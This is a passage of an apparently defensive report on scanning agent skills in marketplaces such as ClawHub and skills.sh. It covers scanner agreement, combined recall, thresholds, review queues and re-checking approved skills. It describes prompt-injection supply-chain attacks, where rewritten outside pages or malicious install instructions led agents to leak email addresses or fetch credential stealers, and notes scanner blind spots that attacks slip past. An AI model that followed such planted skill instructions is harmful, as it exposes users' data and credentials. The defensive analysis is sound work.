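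Many pipelines work in stages, and each stage examines only what the previous one flagged. This is a form of the "all" rule. With two stages, the pipeline's recall is *r*₁ × *c*₂, where *r*₁ is the first stage's recall and *c*₂ is the share of the malicious skills it flags that the second stage also flags. The formula is exact even if the stages aren't independent, as long as the operator measures *c*₂ on skills the first stage flagged. If a scanner flags 93% of malicious skills and reviewers recognize 80% of those, the pipeline catches 74%. The reviewers can reduce false alarms, but they can't catch the 7% of malicious skills that the scanner missed.

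### Shared blind spots

Scanners' errors are rarely independent, because some attacks are harder for every scanner of a given type to detect. Suppose half the malicious skills in a marketplace contain harmful code and the other half contain only harmful instructions. Two rule-based scanners each catch 95% of the code attacks and 5% of the instruction-only attacks, so each has an overall recall of 50%. The formula for independent errors predicts that rejecting any skill flagged by either scanner would catch 75% of the malicious skills. It would actually catch about 55%, even if the scanners' errors were independent within each half, because the second scanner mostly catches the same code attacks as the first.

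Based on the separate recalls in Yang and colleagues' results, the rules of skill-scanner and SkillSpector would together catch 69% of all malicious skills in the test if their errors were independent. But they would together catch at most about 19% of the attacks written in ordinary language, even if the two never caught the same skill.

A weak scanner can also spoil a combination. On the unfamiliar sources in Wang and colleagues' *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), SkillFortify and the rules of skill-scanner and SkillSpector together caught at most 27.8% of the malicious skills. They wrongly flagged at least 49.9% of the harmless ones, because SkillFortify alone flagged that share.

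Dividing the work between checks can also create a blind spot. SkillSpector instructs its language-model analyzers not to report the kinds of pattern that its fixed rules are supposed to find. Yang and colleagues explain that an attack can escape both when the rules fail to match such a pattern. Neither part identified the attack in 134 of the 454 misses they recorded for SkillSpector with a model, although this gap may not explain all 134. An operator who gives each check its own area should therefore have at least one check that covers everything.

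### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the results of VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector on their 67,453 ClawHub skills. They counted a skill as flagged if the scanner rated it suspicious or malicious, and as not flagged if the result was missing or out of date.

| Flagged by | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
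| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
| Two of the three | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

The rule for combining the three scanners' results would greatly affect how much of the catalogue is flagged. Accepting a flag from any one scanner would mark 52.8% of the catalogue, a majority vote would mark 9.6%, and requiring flags from all three would mark 0.69%.

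Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had only one. Agreement was also low after correcting for chance. Static analysis and SkillSpector, the pair that agreed most by this measure, gave the same result for 55.1% of skills. Two scanners that flagged skills at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on 51.1%. Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance (4.0 percentage points) by the largest possible improvement (48.9 points), which gives 0.082. The other two pairs scored 0.054 and 0.045.

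Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners rarely agree, but this is partly because SkillSpector flags so many skills. It flagged 48.7% of all skills and static analysis flagged only 6.6%, so static analysis could not have matched most of SkillSpector's flags. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their kappa would have been only about 0.14. Calculations from the published counts show that it flagged 79% of those skills and 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged. SkillSpector also produced 91% of the flags raised by only one scanner. VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so their low agreement is harder to explain by a difference in flag rates. They had 586 flagged skills in common, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

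Low overlap could mean that the scanners complement each other. Koc and colleagues favour this explanation because the scanners examine different things. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's judge rated suspicious but only 6.8% of those it rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones.

But the judge had the scanners' results before it reached those verdicts. If it simply follows VirusTotal's results on malware, VirusTotal will appear good at finding malicious skills whether or not it is.

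Low overlap could equally mean that the scanners are often wrong. If two scanners each flag 100 skills, with none in common, they may have found 200 malicious skills or raised 200 false alarms. The overlap is zero in both cases, so distinguishing between the two cases requires labels that don't depend on the scanners.

The three scanners raised 190 flags on 156 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, so at most 34 of the skills can have had two or more flags. A majority vote would therefore have flagged no more than 17% of the skills that ClawHub went on to block.

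### An audit with human labels

Xiong and Zhang provide the missing labels in their audit of three checks on ClawHub: a language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal. All three had given a usable result for 61,990 skills in June 2026, and their results differed for 23,702 of these.

The researchers kept a skill only if its latest version matched a copy archived in March and every file had the right size and hash, so that people and scanners would judge the same files. That left 276 skills, 122 flagged by at least one scanner and 154 flagged by none. They grouped the flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them and the unflagged skills by how much privileged access their text suggested, then sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills from these groups.

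Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on "flag" for 69 skills and "do not flag" for 111. The published rates weight each sampled skill by the number of skills it represents, so they describe the pool of 276. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
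|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) | 67.40% (56–78%) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) | 74.84% (57–92%) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) | 50.74% (39–63%) |

Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24.16% still deserved a flag according to the annotators.

### What the three scanners catch together

Xiong and Zhang don't report how the scanners would perform in combination, so the results below are calculated from the figures in their table.

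1. Let *D* be the number of skills in the pool that deserved a flag. The language-model scanner correctly flagged 0.6106*D* skills and wrongly flagged 0.1872(276 − *D*). Its precision is 67.4% only if *D* is about 107. The other two rows of the table give the same number.
2. All three scanners missed 24.16% of the 154 unflagged skills, or about 37.
3. At least one scanner therefore caught about 70 of the 107, a recall of 65%.
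4. The other 52 of the 122 flagged skills were false alarms. The pool contained about 169 skills that didn't deserve a flag, so the false-positive rate is 31% and the specificity is 69%.

For the majority and "all" rules, the published figures give only limits:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61% | 19% |
| Any of the three | 65% | 31% |
| Majority | 21–43% | 4–8% |
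| All three | At most 22% | At most 5% |

If the three scanners' detections were independent, flagging a skill when any of them flags it would give a recall of 77%. Assuming independence considerably overstates the benefit of combining them, because the language-model scanner caught most of what the other two caught.

The two additional scanners flagged about 25 skills that the language-model scanner had passed, but only four or five of these deserved a flag. That is a smaller share than among the skills no scanner had flagged, where 24% deserved one. A reviewer with time for 25 more skills would probably have done just as well picking them at random from the unflagged ones. For these skills and labels, the low overlap between scanners was therefore mostly due to error.

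That conclusion doesn't necessarily extend to malicious skills. The annotators' standard for a flag was much broader than malice, and about 39% of the pool met it. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, a pool of 276 would contain about one. VirusTotal is mainly meant to detect known malware, which this audit hardly tests, so removing it because of these results would be a mistake.

The pool is also small and unusual, with fewer than one in 200 of the skills that all three scanners covered and none that were new or updated after the March archive. The intervals are wide, so the combined figures are uncertain too. Xiong and Zhang also report that the labelling departed from their planned protocol in some respects. The 65% is therefore a rough estimate, but the comparison with the language model alone is more reliable because both figures come from the same skills.

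### Tests of voting

The marketplace study in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* provides data for comparing the "any" and "all" rules on real malicious skills. Reviewers confirmed 131 malicious skills among those that Locate-and-Judge or the full reading flagged. Locate-and-Judge flagged 109 of them and the full reading flagged 81, so 59 were flagged by both. By the same calculation, only three of the 27 false alarms were flagged by both.

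Requiring both flags would have removed 24 of the 27 false alarms but missed 72 of the 131 malicious skills. These counts exclude the security tools and the skills the reviewers couldn't agree on.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many malicious skills both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same calculation here gives 109 × 81/59, or about 150 malicious skills, of which both methods would have missed about 19. This again assumes independence. The methods share a model, so they may miss the same skills, and the true number could be higher. If they specialize in different attacks, the estimate is too high.

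*Beyond F1* (2026) tested the "any" rule on scanners for AI model files rather than skills or plugins. One scanner, ModelAudit, detected all 70 malicious families of files and wrongly flagged 60 of 65 harmless ones. Adding two more scanners changed neither number. They had no malicious families left to catch, and under this rule they could not remove ModelAudit's false alarms.

Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, tested a jury of three language models from different companies as the last stage of a pipeline:

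1. Fixed rules and other cheap checks produce a risk score between 0 and 1. Skills below 0.3 pass.
2. A language model performs four separate tasks. It checks whether the instructions fit the stated purpose, whether the permissions are justified, whether the skill conceals anything, and whether its files are consistent. A weighted sum of the four scores decides whether the skill goes to the jury.
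3. The three jurors vote. If they disagree, they read each other's evidence and vote again. Two votes for "malicious" are then enough to block the skill. If two jurors vote "safe" and one votes "malicious", the pipeline holds the skill and sends it to a person.

They tried this on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills:

| Stages used | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | 100% | 31.6% |
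| Cheap checks and four tasks | 100% | 8.4% |
| All stages, including the jury | 94.5% | 1.5% |

The jury removed 23 of the 28 remaining false alarms but also cleared three of 55 malicious skills. The pipeline blocks or holds a skill if even one juror votes "malicious" in the final round, so all three jurors must have ended up calling those three skills safe. If each juror independently missed 10% of malicious skills, all three would miss the same one only about once in a thousand, far less often than happened here. Some of this agreement may have come from the discussion, but using models from different companies clearly didn't remove their shared blind spots.

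The jurors remained divided over only four of the 83 skills they saw. One of these, grok-scraper, was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have let it through. Holding all four caught it, though the other three appear to be false alarms. That trade-off is reasonable when a person is available to look at them.

The first stage's 100% recall is weak evidence that it would catch new malicious skills, because Hou and Yang chose the threshold of 0.3 knowing that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the benchmark scored 0.35. When Gandhi and colleagues ran SkillSieve on 556 skills from SkillTrustBench, its recall was substantially lower than their own scanner's. They also describe misses in which static filters cleared a skill before a language model could examine it. Most of these skills had no obvious signs of malice. A first-stage filter needs its own test on new skills, since later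 stages can't correct its misses.

Another option is to run one scanner several times and take a majority vote. This can reduce the effect of random changes in verdict, which are common with A.I.G and SkillSpector, but it can't correct an error the scanner makes every time, such as dismissing all attacks that contain no code.

### Judges and learned weights

Unlike a vote, a judge can consider why a check raised a flag. The best controlled evidence that this helps is the experiment in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, where adding a sandbox record raised a language-model judge's recall and removed most of its false alarms. But static findings alone made the same judge miss more attacks, perhaps because it treated weak or absent findings as a sign that a skill was safe. Because more evidence can make a judge worse, an operator should retest the judge after adding or removing a scanner.

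When given all the evidence, the system in that paper matched the recall of Cisco's scanner running a small language model and raised far fewer false alarms. But the system used a much larger model for its final decisions, so combining evidence can't explain the whole difference. The researchers also point out that they didn't compare their judge with a simpler way of combining the same evidence, such as a vote.

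*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) presents another judge, which receives the skill's contents and a structured list of differences between what the skill declares and what it does. On 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, it had a recall of 92.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. A language model that only read the skills had a lower false-positive rate, 0.6%, but missed more attacks from every source. On malicious skills from real marketplaces, recall rose from 31.8% without the list to 63.6% with it, so the judge still missed more than a third of them. The system also includes an override rule, which may account for part of the gain.

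An operator can also train a model to weight the signals instead of relying on a judge. Hou and Yang trained one on the signals from their first-stage checks. It reached an F1 score of 0.918 on skills set aside from the same collection, but missed some malicious skills at every threshold they tried. Its F1 score fell to 0.671 on skills by authors who were missing from the training data. Hou and Yang therefore kept the hand-set score for the first stage and used the learned model only as an optional shortcut for blocking obvious cases. The shortcut reduced the number of skills that needed the later stages from 161 to 109, with the same recall and two more false alarms.

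Koc and colleagues suggest learning weights for whole scanners without human labels, by assuming that each scanner makes errors and estimating its accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them. They haven't tested this. The method would need to allow for shared errors, or it could rate two scanners as reliable when they agree only because they have the same blind spot.

Two pipelines pass difficult cases to human reviewers, but neither study measured what the reviewers add. *The Devil Wears Markdown* provides for human review after three inconclusive rounds, but none of the 140 test skills reached that stage. Hou and Yang counted their four disputed skills as malicious and didn't report what a reviewer decided. Liu and colleagues' rough estimate for their filter, sandbox and reviewers together is still the closest to a test of the whole sequence.

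### Measuring a combination

An organization with a labelled reference set can avoid the independence formulas altogether.

1. Run every check on the same skills and save each result separately. Record errors and missing results as such. If they count as "not flagged", the "any" rule loses recall without anyone noticing.
2. Count the combinations of results separately for malicious and harmless skills. Three checks that each flag or pass a skill give eight combinations.
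3. Calculate the recall and false-positive rate of each rule directly from these counts. For a judge, use its actual verdicts.
4. For each check, count the malicious skills that only it caught and the harmless skills that only it flagged. Suppose a third scanner catches two more malicious skills out of 100 and flags 12 more harmless ones out of 100. At a prevalence of 0.3%, it would add about 2,000 false alarms for each additional malicious skill.
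5. Repeat the count for each kind of attack. A malware scanner may add little overall and still be the only check that recognizes a known password stealer. In that case, let its malware detections block a skill and treat its weaker warnings as evidence for the judge.
6. Test the chosen rule on skills that played no part in choosing it. With several checks, thresholds and rules to choose from, one combination will look good on a small set by luck.

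## Setting thresholds and sending flagged skills to people

Most scanners and combinations of scanners produce a score or a severity level, and the marketplace chooses the threshold at which a skill is flagged. A lower threshold catches more malicious skills but also flags more harmless ones. Malicious skills are so rare that most flagged skills are harmless at almost any useful threshold, so the choice depends largely on how many flags people can review and what happens to a skill while it awaits review.

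### What a flag and a pass are worth

A marketplace with 10,000 skills would contain 30 malicious ones at the 0.3% rate suggested earlier for planning. If its scanner matched the best overall result in Yang and colleagues' test, it would have a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%.

- Of the 30 malicious skills, the scanner flags about 28 and passes about 2.
- Of the 9,970 harmless skills, it flags about 628 and passes about 9,342.
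- Only 28 of the 656 flagged skills are malicious, a precision of about 4%.
- Among the 9,344 skills that pass, about one in 4,450 is malicious, compared with one in 333 before the scan.

A flag is therefore weak evidence of malice, while a pass makes malice about 13 times less likely. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the chance that a passed skill is malicious is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

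The same scanner gives very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision | Malicious among passed skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 28 | 628 | 4% | 1 in 4,450 |
| 1% | 93 | 624 | 13% | 1 in 1,330 |
| 10% | 930 | 567 | 62% | 1 in 120 |

During a bulk upload like ClawHavoc, flags become much more reliable, but a pass offers the least reassurance just when users need it most.

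These calculations assume that benchmark rates hold in the marketplace. On SkillSafetyBench, the same scanner and model caught about 29% of malicious skills. With that recall and the same false-positive rate, passing the scan would lower the chance that a skill is malicious only from one in 333 to about one in 440.

### How much deployed scanners flag

Scanners on ClawHub flag far more than 6% of skills. Yang and colleagues collected 84,560 usable SkillSpector audits and 83,473 A.I.G audits from the site. The table also includes results from Xiong and Zhang's audit of three ClawHub scanners across 61,990 skills.

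| Result on ClawHub | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| SkillSpector reports a finding of at least low severity | 91.4% |
| A.I.G reports a finding of at least low severity | 55.2% |
| SkillSpector reports a high or critical finding | 50.4% |
| SkillSpector advises against installation | 45.8% |
| At least one of Xiong and Zhang's three scanners flags the skill | 39.0% |
| A.I.G reports a high or critical finding | 28.0% |
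| All three of Xiong and Zhang's scanners flag the skill | 0.7% |

If 0.3% of the skills on the site are malicious, then even if SkillSpector catches all of them, only about one in 150 of the skills it advises against is malicious. Someone who ignored all of these warnings would rarely install a malicious skill, and would have no reason to treat an accurate warning differently from the rest. Neither study measured how often users heed these warnings.

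The table also suggests that the benchmark rates may be too low for a real marketplace. In Yang and colleagues' test, SkillSpector blocked 7–22% of harmless skills, depending on the model. Nearly all ClawHub skills are presumably not malicious, so SkillSpector must be advising against roughly 45% of the non-malicious ones there. A.I.G blocked 7–14% of harmless skills in the test, where one high-severity finding was enough for a block, but 28% of ClawHub skills have such a finding. The test left out risky and suspicious skills, which may explain part of the difference, and ClawHub may run the scanners with a different model. An operator should scan a few hundred of its own listings before estimating how many flags it will have to handle.

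Acting only on the most severe label would shorten the review queue, but some scanners rarely assign it. In Xiong and Zhang's data, the language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. VirusTotal rated 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

### What people add, and how long it takes

When reviewers see only flagged skills, total recall is the scanner's recall times the reviewers' recall (the share of flagged malicious skills that they confirm). Nobody has published that share, so the table applies assumed values to the 30 malicious skills in the example.

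| Reviewer recall (assumed) | Confirmed | Cleared by mistake | Missed by the scanner | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 11 | 2 | 56% |
| 80% | 22 | 6 | 2 | 74% |
| 95% | 27 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 100% | 28 | 0 | 2 | 93% |

Reviewers miss more malicious skills than the scanner does unless they recognize more than about 92% of those they are given. If they recognize 80%, even a perfect scanner would raise total recall only from 74% to 80%. Improving the reviewers to 95% would raise it to 88% with the existing scanner. An operator with a good scanner may therefore gain more from giving reviewers better evidence and training than from adding another scanner.

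Reviewers also mistake some harmless skills for malicious ones. If they did this for 5% of the 628 false alarms, they would block 31 harmless skills, more than the 22 malicious ones they would confirm at a recall of 80%. Because they see more than 20 harmless skills for every malicious one, they could also easily get into the habit of clearing everything.

The time needed depends on how thoroughly they read. These times per skill are also assumptions:

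| Review of 656 flagged skills | Total time |
|---|---|
| One reader, 1 minute each | 11 hours |
| One reader, 10 minutes each | 109 hours |
| Two readers, 30 minutes each | 656 hours |

If reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag and recognize 80% of the malicious skills they review, each confirmed malicious skill would take about five hours of reading. One minute might be enough to recognize a fake prerequisite, but not to follow the expert procedure described earlier.

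A growing marketplace also has to keep up with new skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 26,229 of the skills listed on ClawHub in June dated from March, an average of about 850 a day. The scanner in the example would have flagged about 55 a day, which would take more than nine hours to read at ten minutes per skill. A scanner that flagged 28% would have created about 40 hours of work a day, not counting updates to existing skills.

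### Why the Python Package Index stopped using its alerts

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public catalogue of Python software packages, introduced automated malware checks in 2020, but two years later its administrators had stopped using the alerts and disabled the checks. To find out why, Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and one academic security researcher for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), which appeared in 2023 as *Bad Snakes*.

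The interviewees said an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, with each report taking roughly one minute. PyPI was publishing about 20,000 releases a week and removing about 20 malicious packages, so reviewing the real cases alone would take all of that time.

| False-positive rate | False alarms at 20,000 releases a week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 a week |
| 0.1% | 20 a week |
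| 0.01% | 2 a week |
| 0.001% | 1 every five weeks |

The administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high. Vu and colleagues set the ideal at 0.001% or less for passive checks, which scan packages after publication, and lower still for checks that block publication. The three tools they tested had far higher rates. PyPI's own rules, applied only to the installation script, flagged 59% of malicious packages and 15% of randomly chosen harmless ones. Applied to all the Python files, the rules flagged 86% of malicious packages but 94% of popular harmless ones, which contain far more code. Scanners that add up findings may likewise flag large skills because of their size.

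Requiring more alerts before flagging a package sharply reduced recall, and the false-positive rate was still too high to be practical.

The administrators were much more tolerant of misses. They mainly wanted to clear out frequent, low-effort attacks, and they said many malicious packages had almost no real downloads. They also got better alerts from outside researchers, who ran their own scanners, sorted through the false alarms and reported what remained, so a noisy internal scanner would have added little.

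These findings come from only three interviews and describe a site run largely by volunteers in 2022. A marketplace with paid reviewers can accept more false alarms. But people reviewing skills will also eventually stop looking at a queue they can't get through.

### Choosing a threshold by what the next flag costs

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) show what effect different thresholds would have on PyPI. They ran a machine-learning detector on about 91,800 releases from 37 days. Of these, 216 (0.24%) were malicious, close to the 0.3% prevalence in the example above.

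| False-positive limit | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Precision | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 27,478 | 0.8% | 748 |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% | 253 |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 69% | 3 |

The differences between rows are more useful for choosing a threshold than the rows themselves. Moving from 0.1% to 1% catches 88 more malicious packages but adds 700 false alarms, or about eight per additional catch. Moving from 1% to 10% catches only 16 more and adds 8,371 false alarms, or about 520 per additional catch. At one minute per alert, each additional catch adds about eight minutes of wasted review in the first case and almost nine hours in the second. Most marketplaces would probably accept only the first increase.

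Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI and say it fits the administrators' 20 minutes a week. It would produce about 15 false alarms and about 17 correct flags a week, and someone has to read both. That would take 33 minutes, unless the correct flags replace reports that administrators already handle. The setting is also ten times less strict than the 0.01% that the administrators had rejected.

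A company can use a much lower threshold because it has to check only the small part of the catalogue it uses. Montaruli and colleagues ran the same detector on 1,596 releases of the packages that one large software company depends on. At the 10% setting, it raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.2 a day, and at the 30% setting it raised 3.5 a day. The actual false-positive rate at the 10% setting was 2.9%, perhaps because a company's dependencies are better made than the average new release. No attack occurred in those packages during the study, so the researchers couldn't measure recall on them.

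These numbers are for code packages, and a skill scanner's will be different. An operator can produce the same table for skills by running the scanner on its labelled reference set at several thresholds and adjusting the counts to the expected prevalence.

### Block, hold, warn or pass

Depending on the flag, a marketplace can block a skill permanently, hold it until a person decides, or list it with a warning.

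| Action | Suitable evidence | If the skill is harmless | If the skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Known malware, or an attack that reviewers have confirmed | The publisher loses the listing and has to appeal | Nobody can install it from this marketplace |
| Hold | A serious flag on a new version, or a scan that failed | Publication is late | It stays hidden unless a reviewer clears it |
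| Warn | A specific risk that some users may accept | Some users avoid a useful skill | Users who ignore the warning install it |
| Pass | No flag that needs action | No cost | Users install it without a warning |

The case for blocking depends on how the two kinds of error compare. Let *q* be the probability that a skill is malicious given the evidence, *c* the cost of blocking a harmless skill and *h* the harm from listing a malicious one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *qh* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means that

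*q* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If listing a malicious skill is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the marketplace should block a skill when the probability that it is malicious is above 4.8%. A flag from the scanner in the example gives a probability of only 4.3%, which is too low to justify blocking. If listing a malicious skill were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be 1% and a flag would be enough, but the marketplace would then block about one in 16 harmless skills, and many of their publishers might leave. Holding flagged skills for review is usually better if reviewers can keep up.

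Automatic blocking needs strong evidence that false alarms are rare, and a clean test result may not provide it. ClawHub's static rules raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills, but their true false-positive rate could still be 0.5%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.995⁵⁹¹, or about 5%. In general, after no errors in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

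At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 340 harmless skills would be blocked among the 67,453 in ClawHub's May snapshot. If 0.3% of the skills were malicious, the static rules, with a recall of 7.4%, would block only about 15 of the malicious ones. To show that a rule meets PyPI's ideal false-positive rate of 0.001%, a test would need about 300,000 harmless skills and no false alarms.

A marketplace can better estimate a rule's false-positive rate by running it on the whole catalogue before letting it block anything. If the rule flags 20 of 67,453 skills, its false-positive rate on that catalogue can't be much above 0.03%, even if every flag is wrong. A reviewer can then read all 20 flagged skills.

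Some findings are too weak to justify even holding a skill. For example, skillscan-security reports undeclared network access in 48% of malicious skills and 29% of harmless ones, so this finding raises the probability that a skill is malicious only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Such findings can help order the review queue, but a separate warning for each one would only add to the warnings that users ignore.

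A marketplace's warning should describe what the skill does. Vu, Newman and Meyers, in *Hunting malware on package repositories*, point out that "6 alerts" is hard to evaluate, while a list of the addresses a package contacts is easier to understand. The same detail helps reviewers, who can confirm a specific claim faster than they can search a whole folder.

### Which flags to read first

Xiong and Zhang recommend a prioritized review queue rather than an automatic blocklist. They also suggest a separate queue for skills whose files are missing or unreadable, so that nobody mistakes a failed check for a clean result.

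Reviewers can prioritize flagged skills by popularity. The most-downloaded tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. If flags are spread evenly across the catalogue, reviewers could cover nearly half of the downloads by reading about 66 of the 656 flagged skills in the example. But new malicious skills start with no downloads, so a queue based on popularity alone would reach them last. It makes sense to reserve some of the reviewers' time for new skills with serious findings, such as instructions to download and run a program.

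The queue also needs a rule for flags that reviewers can't settle. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, the two reviewers couldn't agree on 121 of 359 flagged skills. At that rate, about 220 of the 656 flags in the example would remain disputed. Listing those skills by default would let through any malicious ones, while holding them all indefinitely would punish many honest publishers. A reasonable compromise is to keep a disputed new skill hidden until its publisher explains or removes the flagged behaviour, and to show a warning on an established skill while reviewers look for more evidence.

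### Reviewing unflagged skills at random

If reviewers read only flagged skills, they can't measure the scanner's recall. They can estimate how many malicious skills it missed by also reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they find *m* malicious skills in a sample of *n*, and *N* skills were unflagged, the estimate is *N* × *m*/*n*.

At normal prevalence, this takes a lot of reading. The example has about two malicious skills among the 9,344 that passed, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none. The 3/*n* shortcut would then give an upper limit of about 93 missed skills. After 3,000 clean reviews, the limit would fall to about nine. Since the scanner flagged 28 malicious skills, its recall would be at least 75%. At ten minutes per skill, those reviews would take 500 hours, more than four times as long as reviewing every flagged skill. The limit assumes that reviewers recognize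 every malicious skill they read.

Small samples are much better at revealing a large new attack that the scanner misses completely. ClawHavoc skills made up 335 of the 2,857 skills in Koi's first audit. If a scanner had passed all 335, a random sample of 25 unflagged skills would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading 25 skills takes around four hours, so a marketplace could do this daily during rapid growth and weekly at other times.

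Random review also finds problems other than malice. In Xiong and Zhang's small pool, about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still deserved human attention. When a problem is that common, 100 reviews are enough to estimate its share to within about eight percentage points.

An operator can use reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily from unflagged skills that handle credentials, contact outside addresses or score just below the threshold. Every unflagged skill should still have some chance of selection, and any estimate from the sample has to weight each result by the number of skills it represents. If the sampled skills go into the same queue as the flagged ones, with the scanner's verdicts hidden, reviewers can't clear them just because the scanner did.

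## Checking again after a skill is approved

Approval covers only the files and outside pages that the reviewer inspected, but agents tend to treat it as covering later changes too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) explains that a user's consent is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version. A changed skill therefore keeps the permissions the user gave the original, and the user gets no notice of the change.

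### How an approved skill can change

A skill's author can publish an update after approval, and so can anyone who takes over the author's account. The risk depends partly on where the marketplace keeps the files. According to *Context Matters* (2026), ClawHub distributes its own copy of each skill, while skills.sh downloads skills directly from GitHub. The files behind a skills.sh listing can therefore change without a new submission. The researchers found 121 skills, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, whose listings led to seven repositories that a stranger could have taken over. They reserved the account names to prevent this.

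A skill's behaviour can also change while its files stay the same. If a script uses a software package without specifying a version, the computer may install a newer, malicious version the next time the script runs. Skills written by language models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist, and an attacker can later register one of those names.

Linked pages pose the same problem. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 (12%) referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those skills had 6.7 million installations in total. Many of the pages are probably harmless, but whoever controls one can rewrite it after the review.

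### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested this weakness with a harmless skill for designing landing pages. Volunteers accepted it into a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh. AIR then changed an outside page that the skill relied on, and agents followed the new instructions, which only had them send AIR the user's email address.

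The scanners correctly found no malicious code in the submitted files. The review failed because neither the scanners nor the volunteers had established who controlled the page, and nobody checked the page again.

AIR itself disclosed the test, and others have confirmed parts of its account. Hoppe traced the proposal, the review and the skill file on GitHub. The security company Trail of Bits had also got test skills past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

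But AIR is the only source for the claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents and that some of them were on corporate accounts. It counted the agents from the email addresses it received. It also had a commercial reason to present a large number, because it was launching its own managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same report.

### The Zenity campaign

The attackers that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh were real, and they changed the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives enough dates to reconstruct what happened in July and August 2026:

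- 2 July: An account copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name.
- 5 July: skills.sh showed the first installs. The skills were still unchanged copies of the real ones.
- 6 July: The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository.
- 11 July: The attacker added malicious installation instructions to the skills, which appeared on the site's trending list that day.
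- 1 August: Zenity's researchers noticed the skills while looking for malware to study for a conference talk. When they ran them in isolation, they observed the theft of credentials.
- 2 August: Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The malicious instructions were therefore available for 22 days, on a site where three companies audit skills.

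By the end, the skills.sh counters for this family totaled more than 1.7 million installs. Most of these probably came after the change, since the trending list for 11 July showed only about 46,600 installs across six of the skills. But the total counts installs, not people, and installing a skill did not by itself run the malicious code. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

The removals by Vercel and Microsoft support Zenity's account, as do public malware records for two related Python packages. The same attacker had published both on PyPI, where outside researchers detected one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The comparison isn't entirely fair to skills.sh, because the Python packages contained the password-stealing program, while the skills led agents to download it. Despite the quick detection, PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July,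 13 days after the first one appeared.

### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Rechecking also matters for skills that were harmful when the marketplace first scanned them. Unit 42 looked for such skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had introduced VirusTotal and ClawScan. It found five that remained available:

- Two were the 17 May skills with ClawHavoc-style prerequisites, which posed as trading assistants. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.
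- One delivered a known data-stealing program and was built to avoid full inspection. The security company JFrog had disclosed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
- One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations after installation by editing an outside file.
- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token cheaply before outside buyers arrived.

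After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. JFrog's earlier disclosure independently supports one of the findings. The evidence for the others comes mainly from Unit 42's own analysis, although it published file hashes that other researchers can use to look for the same skills. Unit 42's parent company sells security products for agents, and some of Unit 42's classifications are debatable. The financial adviser skill clearly served its publisher's interests, but whether it was malicious depends on how much a skill must harm the user to meet the definition.

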